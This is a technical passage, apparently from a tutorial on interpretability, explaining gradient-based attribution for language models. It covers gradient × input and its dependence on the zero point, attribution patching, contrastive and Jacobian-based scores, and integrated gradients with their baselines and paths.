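Gradient × input estimates how much the output would lose if the embedding shrank to zero, so the score depends on which vector counts as zero. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to compensate. Suppose a unit computes $z = wx + b$, with $w = 2$, $x = 3$ and $b = 1$, so that $z = 7$. If we subtract 5 from every input and raise $b$ to 11, the input becomes −2, while $z$ is still 7 and the slope is still 2. But gradient × input goes from 6 to −4. The network gives the same output for every example, yet an input that seemed to support the output now seems to count against it.

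In general, if the shift is a vector $m$, changing the bias from $b$ to $b - w\cdot m$ cancels it. The gradient does not change, but the sum of gradient × input over the shifted numbers changes by $g\cdot m$. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on two networks that recognised handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3 per cent accurate and produced identical gradient maps, but their gradient × input maps differed. A black background pixel has the value 0 in the first network, so it must score zero whatever its gradient. In the second network, the fully white pixels that make up the digit have the value 0, so they score zero instead. With a different shift, Kindermans and colleagues made a pattern of checkered boxes appear in the gradient × input map of a digit.

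Token embeddings have no natural zero either. GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to its embedding before the first layer. We could add any vector $m$ to all the embeddings and subtract it from all the position vectors without changing the sums the first layer receives. Every gradient would stay the same, but gradient × input would change by $g\cdot m$ at each token. A user also has to decide whether "input" means the embedding alone or the sum of embedding and position vector, which affects the product but not the gradient. Lopardo and colleagues use the sum.

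One weakness of the plain gradient is that it depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input to the digit network doubled and the first layer's weights halved, the outputs would be the same but all the gradients would halve. Gradient × input would not change, because the doubled input would offset the halved gradient. A common scale factor doesn't affect how tokens rank within one prompt, but it matters when researchers compare scores between models.

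In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use gradient × input to compare language models. They gave 239 open models the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and scored every question token for its effect on the log-probability of each answer option. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers divided each token's score evenly among its characters and then added up the character scores within each word. They compressed the results into one vector per model and used these vectors to predict which pairs of models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. The predictions were 86.7 per cent accurate, against 81.5 per cent for the best of five baselines, although that baseline did slightly better on a measure of how well it ranked the pairs.

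So the scores carry information about a model's origins, but this does not make them faithful explanations of individual answers, because a score can be distinctive without being accurate. The dependence on zero may even help in tracing a model's origins, since a fine-tuned model often keeps an embedding table close to its parent's, so the two models share the same arbitrary zero.

### The same product inside the model

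A gradient is available for any vector inside a model, not only for the embeddings. When researchers multiply the gradient at an internal vector, or activation, by a change in that activation, they call the method attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should lead to "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The output of interest, $M$, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To find out which parts of the model carry the information about who gave the bag, a researcher can run the corrupted prompt, replace one activation with its value from the clean run, and see how far $M$ moves towards "Mary". This is activation patching, and it needs a new forward pass for every activation. Attribution patching estimates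 the result instead:

$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_{a} M$$

where $a$ is the activation and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. If the replacement were the zero vector rather than the clean activation, the right-hand side would be gradient × input with its sign reversed. With two embeddings in place of the two activations, it is the HotFlip estimate for swapping one word for another. The names overlap in practice: Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, call the version with a difference between two runs "input × gradient". Using a difference also removes the problem of the constant shift, because adding the same vector to both activations leaves the difference unchanged.

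Estimating the effect of every such replacement takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads in each of its 48 layers, so patching each head at each position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000.

The estimate was fairly accurate for small activations, such as the output of a single attention head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole vector at a position. Gradient × input at the embeddings may also be unreliable, since shrinking an embedding to zero replaces the whole vector a position starts with. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure in which attribution patching gives low scores to components that matter. Nanda considers such misses more harmful than false alarms when the method is used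 as a first search. Researchers can check a high-scoring component by patching it, but they are unlikely to check one ranked near the bottom.

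## Choosing which output to differentiate

A gradient explains only the number that the researcher differentiates. A model with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens has 37,000 logits, 37,000 probabilities, and any combination of them to choose from. In Nanda's example about John and Mary, the chosen output was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The logit of "Mary" alone, or its probability, would have given different scores.

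### One prompt, several gradients

Once we know the gradients of the logits, the others follow. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, then $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and so

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_i = p_i\,\nabla\log p_i, \qquad \nabla(z_i - z_k) = \nabla z_i - \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the logit minus an average over the whole vocabulary, in which likely tokens count most.

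The toy vocabulary is again "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 5, 2 and 1, and this time "capital" and "France" are each assumed to have an embedding of one number. Raising the number for "France" raises the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon", each with a slope of 4. Raising the number for "capital" raises the logit of "Paris", with a slope of 2, and lowers that of "Lyon", with a slope of −1. Neither number affects the logit of "the".

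| Output differentiated | Slope at "capital" | Slope at "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | 0.174 | 0.069 |
| Log-odds of "Paris" against all other tokens | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Lyon" | 3 | 0 |
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "the" | 2 | 4 |

All twelve slopes are correct, but "France" ranks first when we differentiate the logit of "Paris", and "capital" ranks first when we differentiate its probability. "France" raises the logits of "Lyon" and "Paris" equally, so "Paris" can gain probability only from "the", which had very little.

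At a single point, the plain gradients of the probability and the log-probability rank input tokens in the same order, because they differ by the factor $p_i$, which is the same for every input token. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, compared the two outputs using integrated gradients on 120 questions put to OLMoE, an open model, and found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between their scores for prompt tokens, where 1 would mean the same order. Integrated gradients combines slopes from many points, and $p_i$ varies between them, so the two outputs weight the points differently. Numerical error may also have contributed, since Nguyen found that the method's scores on this model often did not add up to the total they should. The logit agreed somewhat better with the log-probability (0.57) and the probability (0.62).

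The gradient of the log-probability becomes small when the model is confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns the influence of training documents, shows that this gradient equals the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, times $1-p_i$. The same relation holds for gradients with respect to input tokens. At a probability of 0.999, every token's score is a thousandth of what the log-odds would give. The ranking within one prompt stays the same, but small numerical errors matter more, and a comparison between prompts can reflect the model's confidence more than the role of any word.

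### Adding the same function to every logit

The logit has a more serious problem. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same function of the input to each, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out. Let $g(x)$ be such a function, and define new logits $\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x)$. The probabilities are

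$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

for every input, but the gradient of each logit is now

$$\nabla \tilde z_i = \nabla z_i + \nabla g$$

Since $g$ can be any function, $\nabla g$ can be any vector. So two models can make identical predictions on every prompt but have completely different logit gradients.

In the toy example, let $g$ be 4 times the number for "capital" minus 4 times the number for "France". The slopes of the "Paris" logit change from 2 and 4 to 6 and 0, so "France" goes from the highest score to a score of 0. If both numbers are 1, $g$ is 0 and even the logits for this prompt stay at 5, 2 and 1.

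The other five rows of the table do not change. In a difference of two logits, $\nabla g$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the log-probability, the average over the vocabulary also rises by $\nabla g$, because the probabilities sum to one:

$$\nabla \tilde z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla \tilde z_j = \nabla z_i + \nabla g - \sum_j p_j\nabla z_j - \nabla g = \nabla \log p_i$$

Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to a network's inputs, which changed gradient × input but not the gradient. Shifting the logits changes the gradient itself, so switching to the gradient norm does not help.

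Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the shift to VGG19, an image classifier, by adding ten times the summed activations at the top left of the network's last pooling layer to every logit. The predictions stayed the same, but heat maps made from the gradients of logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a breed of dog. Maps made from the gradients of probabilities did not change. They add that further training would not remove the alteration, because the training error depends only on the probabilities and so its slope with respect to the added term is zero.

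For the same reason, an ordinary model can have a large shared component without any tampering. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for a target token is around −100, most of which is an arbitrary offset. It therefore explains either the logit minus the vocabulary's average logit or the difference between two logits, since neither changes when every logit shifts by the same amount. This argument applies to the numbers that enter the softmax directly. Some models first pass their logits through a tanh function, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows that a common shift before that step changes the predictions.

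The gradient still correctly describes the logit in the shifted toy model, where small changes to "France" leave the logit of "Paris" unchanged. But most people who ask why a model answered "Paris" want to know why "Paris" was likelier than the alternatives, and a single logit does not determine that. Sundararajan and colleagues' implementation invariance does not help, because it applies only to models with identical outputs. If the output is the logit, the original and shifted models compute different functions.

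Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients often look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a classifier's logits partly measure how typical an input is of each class. On this view, the gradient of "dog" shows which pixels would make a picture a more typical dog picture, rather than which ones distinguish the dog from a cat. To test the idea, they trained versions of an image network with an extra objective that either strengthened or weakened this implicit model of typical images. They replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured how well accuracy held up. The strengthened network's gradients were better than the original network's at finding pixels the original network did not need. This fits their suggestion, though it does not show that language models behave the same way. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

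### Why this word and not that one

Another advantage of differences of logits is that they correspond to a more specific question, namely why the model preferred one word to another. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, observe that gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking".

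Their solution is to choose a foil, a token that the model could have predicted instead, and differentiate the difference:

$$g^*_t = \nabla_{x_t}\left(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}}\right), \qquad \text{score}_t = \lVert g^*_t\rVert_1 \ \text{ or } \ g^*_t\cdot x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of input token $t$. The difference between the two logits is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it depends only on the model's predictions. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" supports "barking". With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does, since people more often ask someone to stop a noise than a walk. The toy table has the same pattern: "capital" separates "Paris" from "Lyon", while "France" does most to separate "Paris" from "the".

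Yin and Neubig tested the contrastive approach on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". For 12 types of pair, they wrote rules to find the earlier word that determines which form is correct, here "Katherine". Contrastive scores generally identified this word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. For most scoring methods, the advantage was larger when the word was further from the prediction. However, the test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the correct form, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

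A second experiment asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had scored higher. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The model's prediction was correct in half of the examples. When it was wrong, the students guessed its choice 52.3% of the time even with contrastive scores, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They still mostly expected the model to be right.

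Yin and Neubig also compared thousands of foils for the same target and grouped those that produced similar score maps. When the target was "he", one group consisted entirely of feminine pronouns, including "she", "herself" and "hers", whereas the nearest neighbours of "she" in the embedding table included both masculine and feminine words. The model seems to use similar parts of the context to rule out all the feminine pronouns. A single map for "he" would not show this.

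Researchers have since applied contrastive scores to newer models and longer prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. They looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and a replacement that would correct the answer. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits using gradient × input with some of the backward-pass rules changed. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but the smallest model wrote one where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative score, whereas in a larger model its score was clearly negative.

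On three of the four tests, Tan and colleagues judged that the scores for input tokens alone showed what had gone wrong in most of the cases they analysed. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit in an approximation of 1.0175 to the power of 20. People made these judgements by reading the maps, so the judgements partly reflect how plausible the maps seemed. The method also requires a clear wrong token and a replacement that fixes the answer, and only about a fifth of the failures had both.

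The contrast can involve more than two tokens. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* adds up the probabilities of all the token variants of HIGH, does the same for LOW, and differentiates the log of the ratio of the two sums. *GrAInS* (2025) builds its target from preference pairs of desirable and undesirable responses, and uses the resulting scores to choose which tokens to work from when steering a model's behaviour. If no foil stands out, the target's log-odds compare it with all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

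### Jacobian Scopes

Every choice so far turns the model's final vector into one number before differentiating. Liu and colleagues put several of these choices, and some new ones, into a common form that they call Jacobian Scopes. Let $y$ be the vector at the last position after the final layer and its normalisation step, and let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. The Jacobian

$$J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

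is the table of slopes of every number in $y$ with respect to every number in $x_t$. With 512 numbers in each, it has 262,144 entries for each token.

Instead of computing the full table, Liu and colleagues choose a direction $v$ in the space of final vectors. They differentiate the single number $v^\top y$, holding $v$ fixed, and one backward pass gives $v^\top J_t$ for all the tokens at once. The score of token $t$ is the length of this vector:

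$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2$$

By the same argument as for the gradient norm, it is the furthest that a small step of fixed length in $x_t$ can move $y$ along $v$, to first order and per unit of step. As an example with two numbers in each vector, take

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The token scores 5 when $v = (1, 0)$, the length of $v^\top J_t = (3, 4)$, and 1 when $v = (0, 1)$. The scores explain different things depending on the direction $v$, and Liu and colleagues propose three directions.

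**Semantic Scope** uses the row of the model's last matrix, $W$, that belongs to the target token. The product of this row with $y$ is the target's logit, so the score is the ordinary gradient norm of that logit. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, it linked a prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South". But adding the same vector $c$ to every row of $W$ changes the scores without changing any of the probabilities, because it adds $c^\top y$ to every logit. Using the target's row minus a foil's row would cancel $c$ and give the contrastive gradient norm.

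**Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$, $v = y/\lVert y\rVert$, and measures what affects the length of $y$. The logits are $Wy$, so doubling $y$ doubles all of them. In the toy vocabulary they would become 10, 4 and 2, and the probability of "Paris" would rise from 0.936 to 0.997. A longer vector therefore means a more confident prediction. Changing a token will usually also change the direction of $y$, which Temperature Scope does not measure.

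Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting. They gave the model a series of two-digit numbers from a chaotic system and asked it to continue. The model spread its probability over about twenty neighbouring numbers, including the true value, 84. The gradient of the logit for "84" showed what favoured that number over a step of the series, whereas Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

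**Fisher Scope** concerns the whole distribution. Here a first-order score cannot work. The usual measure of how far a new distribution $p'$ has moved from the original $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $p'$ are identical and positive otherwise. Before the input changes, $p'$ equals $p$, so the divergence is at its minimum, where the slope of a smooth function is zero. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the slope of the divergence with respect to each logit as $p'_i - p_i$, which is also zero at this point. A gradient of the divergence would therefore give every token in every prompt a score of zero.

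The tokens differ only in the second-order term, which measures how sharply the divergence rises from its minimum. With two equally likely tokens, for instance, raising one logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125, and raising it by 0.2 gives about 0.005, four times as much. For a small step $\delta$ in the embedding of token $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W$$

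$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds when $y$ moves in each direction. The matrix in brackets has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on its diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ everywhere else. Each of its rows sums to zero, so adding the same vector to every row of $W$ does not change $F$.

Second derivatives of a language model normally take a lot of computation, but these require only first derivatives of the network. The chain rule multiplies the network's own second derivatives by the slope of the divergence, which is zero, so only $J_t$ and $F$ remain. We can compute $F$ from the model's probabilities and last matrix.

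Averaged over small steps in all directions, the divergence is proportional to

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\lVert u_i^\top J_t\rVert_2^2$$

where the $u_i$ are the principal directions of $F$ and $\lambda_i$ is the distribution's sensitivity to movement along $u_i$. Computing the whole sum would take one backward pass per direction, so Fisher Scope keeps only the most sensitive direction and sets $v = u_1$. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction had about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity on average, and the first ten had about 65 per cent. The shortcut therefore discards a good deal in principle, although adding more directions brought little improvement when Liu and colleagues tested the scores by blanking tokens.

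Fisher Scope suits cases with many acceptable next words. When LLaMA-3.2 3B translated a line of Dante that has no word-for-word English equivalent, its probability was spread over several phrasings, and Fisher Scope connected the prediction to a whole phrase of the Italian. However, the score has no sign and isn't tied to a particular output word, so it can show that "France" strongly affects the next-word distribution but not whether it raises or lowers the probability of "Paris".

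### Answers of several tokens

Most answers are longer than one token, and a model generates each token conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A common shortcut is to explain only the first token. For example, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) differentiates the raw logit of the next word in a story and, if the word has several tokens, generally uses just the first one. This takes less computation than explaining every token, but the first token may be a fragment that many words share.

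The alternative is to score the whole answer. If the answer consists of tokens $y_1$ to $y_L$, its log-probability is a sum, and so is its gradient:

$$\nabla \log p(y_{1:L}\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Wang and colleagues used this sum for the answer options in ABLE, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it for generated answers. Computing its gradient takes a single backward pass. For gradient × input, the score for the whole answer is exactly the sum of the scores for its tokens, but gradient norms do not add up like this. If a prompt token has the gradient (3, 0) for the first answer token and (−3, 1) for the second, the norms are 3 and about 3.2, but the norm for the whole answer is 1 because the opposite effects cancel. A separate map for each answer token would show these effects.

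The sum also gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure of, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches one. In a three-token surname, the model may be unsure of the first token but nearly certain of the other two, so the gradient of the sum mostly explains the first. That is often what a user wants, but a long answer can contain many uncertain choices of wording that don't affect its content.

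When each token of the answer has its own map, the answer's earlier tokens count as inputs and may score higher than the prompt. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps to predict an adjective, although the meaning comes from "black". In the experiment with OLMoE, the answer's earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total score and the question 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to the markers that format a chat. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the prompt hardly mattered.

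Excluding the generated tokens from the map does not change the plain gradients of the prompt tokens, because each gradient is computed with everything else held fixed. It did change the ranking in Nguyen's experiment, which used integrated gradients, because that method changes all the embeddings it explains at the same time. The correlation between the two versions was 0.63.

Scoring the whole answer still assumes that its text stays fixed while the prompt changes. The gradient therefore shows what made this exact wording likely, but not what the model would have written for a different prompt. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for models that reason in writing before they answer, also keeps the response fixed. It masks selected prompt tokens, measures the change in the log-probability of the response or a chosen part of it, and divides that change among the masked tokens.

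When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the choice of which part of the output to differentiate strongly affects the scores. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42" and the final answer is "42". The answer token depends mostly on that sentence, so the numbers in the question may score close to zero, even though they determined the reasoning. Differentiating the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, measures the question's influence on the steps that led to 42, but also its influence on every other word choice in the response.

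## Gradients that vanish at the input, and averaging them along a path

Choosing a suitable output prevents some misleadingly small gradients. For instance, when a model is almost certain of its answer, the answer's probability hardly changes with the input, but its log-odds still have a useful slope. Gradients can also shrink because a function inside the network flattens, and choosing a different output doesn't fix this. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many inputs instead of taking it only at the actual one.

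### Saturation

An input is saturated when it has already had its full effect, so that small changes to it no longer move the output. This happens at an input of 2 in the one-unit network of Sundararajan and colleagues, which has the formula

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The slope is 1 below an input of 1 and 0 above it. At 2, gradient × input is therefore zero along with the gradient, although the output has risen from 0 to 1.

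Words of praise in a film review could saturate a classifier in the same way. Suppose three such words each add 1 to a sum $s$, and the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$, so one word is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. With all three present, $s$ is 3 and the slope for each word is zero. Deleting any one word leaves $s$ at 2 and the output at 1, so single-word deletion also gives each word a score of zero. But deleting all three would take the output from 1 to 0.

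### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

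Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The formula gives one score for each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these scores.

In the one-unit network with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full rise in the output. In the film review, the slope for each word is 1 until $s$ reaches 1, a third of the way along the path, so each word scores ⅓.

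In practice, a program takes the slope at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps, the points in the one-unit network are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. The method also works on the sigmoid. The slope at a lead of 4 gave an estimated fall of only 0.071 if the lead disappeared. Twenty steps from 0 to 4 give 0.459, close to the true fall of 0.482.

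Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear.

### Why the scores add up

The exact scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

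$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives the total change in $g$:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Corners such as the one in ReLU do no harm, provided that the output never jumps and the path merely crosses them.

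The two-token toy network that illustrated backpropagation shows the difference this makes. Its logit is $z = 6x_1 + 3x_2 - x_1x_2$, which equals 10 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. From a baseline of zero, the average slopes are 5 and 2.5, so each token scores 5 and the scores add up to the full 10. Gradient × input gives each token 4, which leaves 2 of the logit unaccounted for.

Completeness also lets users check the calculation, since a sum far from the right total shows that $m$ is too small. Nguyen's scores on OLMoE often failed this check. But passing it does not make an explanation better. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 on BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once. The gap between the sum and its target fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but ablation test results hardly changed.

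### What the axioms secure

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from two axioms. The first, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the one-unit network. Integrated gradients always satisfies it because, by completeness, the score of the one feature that differs equals the whole difference in output. The second axiom is implementation invariance, which integrated gradients satisfies because the gradient does.

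Implementation invariance excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which change the rules of the backward pass and can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Many other methods satisfy it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among them. Sensitivity applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. Almost every number differs between a real prompt and a blank baseline, so this axiom alone puts no condition on the scores.

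Completeness is a stronger requirement, but it still doesn't determine the scores, because any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete set. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and can be swapped without changing the output. Averaging over several paths can also meet this condition, and the resulting scores may differ from those of the straight line. Suppose the output is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1.

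An older method from economics, Shapley–Shubik, instead switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order. Whichever input comes second produces the whole rise, so each scores ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

### What counts as missing

The baseline has at least as much influence on the scores as the path. For images, researchers often use a black picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. The table below shows four common choices applied to the toy network, whose logit is 10. The embeddings of the padding, mask and average baselines are made up for illustration.

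| Baseline for both tokens | Its embedding | Logit at baseline | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Padding token | −1 | −10 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Mask token | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average embedding | 3 | 18 | −7 | −1 | −8 |

Every row satisfies completeness and has the same gradient at the input, (4, 2), but the scores differ. The tokens tie in the first row, token 1 scores higher in the second, and token 2 scores higher in the third. In the last row, both appear to count against the prediction. With the mask baseline, token 1 scores zero because its embedding happens to equal the baseline and so doesn't change along the path.

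Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no information and for which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output for the actual input. For text they use zero embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small magnitude, so a zero embedding represents, in the limit, a word with no importance. They acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid text input.

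The padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, is another frequent choice. Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained and could lie close to that of a meaningful word by accident. The mask token seems safer, since BERT and similar models learn to treat it as a missing word, but GPT-2 has no mask token. Pramanik and colleagues mention the average embedding as one way to blank out a token. This average has the smallest mean squared distance to the embeddings in the table, but it generally doesn't match the embedding of any actual word.

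In Enguehard's ablation tests, integrated gradients did much better with the mask token as its baseline than with padding. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a method that measures importance relative to the mask token has an advantage if the test also replaces words with that token. Gradient × input uses no baseline, yet its results also changed between the two sets of tests, which suggests that each set replaced words with a different token.

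The choice of baseline can also force some scores to be zero. For their translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline in which every embedding was zero except those of the markers at the start and end of the sentence. Since these markers are identical in the baseline and the input, their scores must be zero, however much they affect the output. Nguyen found that the markers in a chat prompt received a large part of the total score. Keeping them in the baseline would have made their scores zero without any change in the model.

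Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, suggest choosing a reference by asking what difference one wants to measure. That difference is clearer when the reference is a second real prompt rather than a blank one. Arora and colleagues use such a reference inside language models, applying integrated gradients along a path between the activations from two prompts. With Nanda's prompts about John and Mary, the scores would explain why the model's preference changes when a different person gives the bag away, but not what the words shared by both prompts contribute to the answer.

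### Paths through points that are no word

The points between "France" and a zero baseline, like those between "France" and "Spain", do not normally correspond to any word. Only the last of the $m$ points in the sum is certain to be real text. Integrated gradients therefore depends mostly on the model's behaviour at inputs it can't receive, while the plain gradient is taken at a real input.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight path with one whose points lie closer to the embeddings of real words. Their algorithm starts at the input word's embedding and chooses an anchor word from its nearest neighbours. It then adjusts any number in the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the corresponding numbers for the word and the baseline, because each number must move in only one direction along the path. The adjusted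 vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. One version chooses the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment.

The scores are still complete because the endpoints are unchanged. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the bent path reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229 on a set of film-review sentences. Some distance remains because the adjustment moves each anchor away from its original word. The bent path also makes the sum harder to calculate accurately. Adding more anchors lengthens the path and can increase the error, so Sanyal and Ren insert extra points halfway between existing ones. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another non-linear path with the same aim.

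Sanyal and Ren reported that their method did better than ordinary integrated gradients on ablation tests in eight of nine combinations of model and data set, using the padding baseline. Enguehard used the mask baseline and found that the straight path of ordinary integrated gradients did better than their method in all nine on one of the same measures, the change in log-odds. This casts doubt on how much the path's distance from real words matters.

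Enguehard identifies a different problem. Even if every point on a path were a real word, all the words would change together, and the sentences in between could mean something quite different or nothing at all. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. If $x^{(i)}$ is the sentence with only word $i$ masked, completeness now applies to each word separately:

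$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the numbers in the word's embedding. Enguehard then rescales the scores across the sentence.

The right-hand side is the effect of masking the word. Before rescaling, the exact score is therefore the same as an ablation score, which needs no gradients. The path integral also divides this effect among the numbers in the embedding, but the method then adds the parts back together. With 50 steps per word, a sentence of 25 words takes 1,250 gradient calculations, whereas measuring the masking effects directly takes 26 forward passes. Enguehard reports about five days of computation for 2,000 longer film reviews with BERT, and recommends fewer steps. The equivalence probably also helps explain why the method did well in tests that mask the highest-scoring words.

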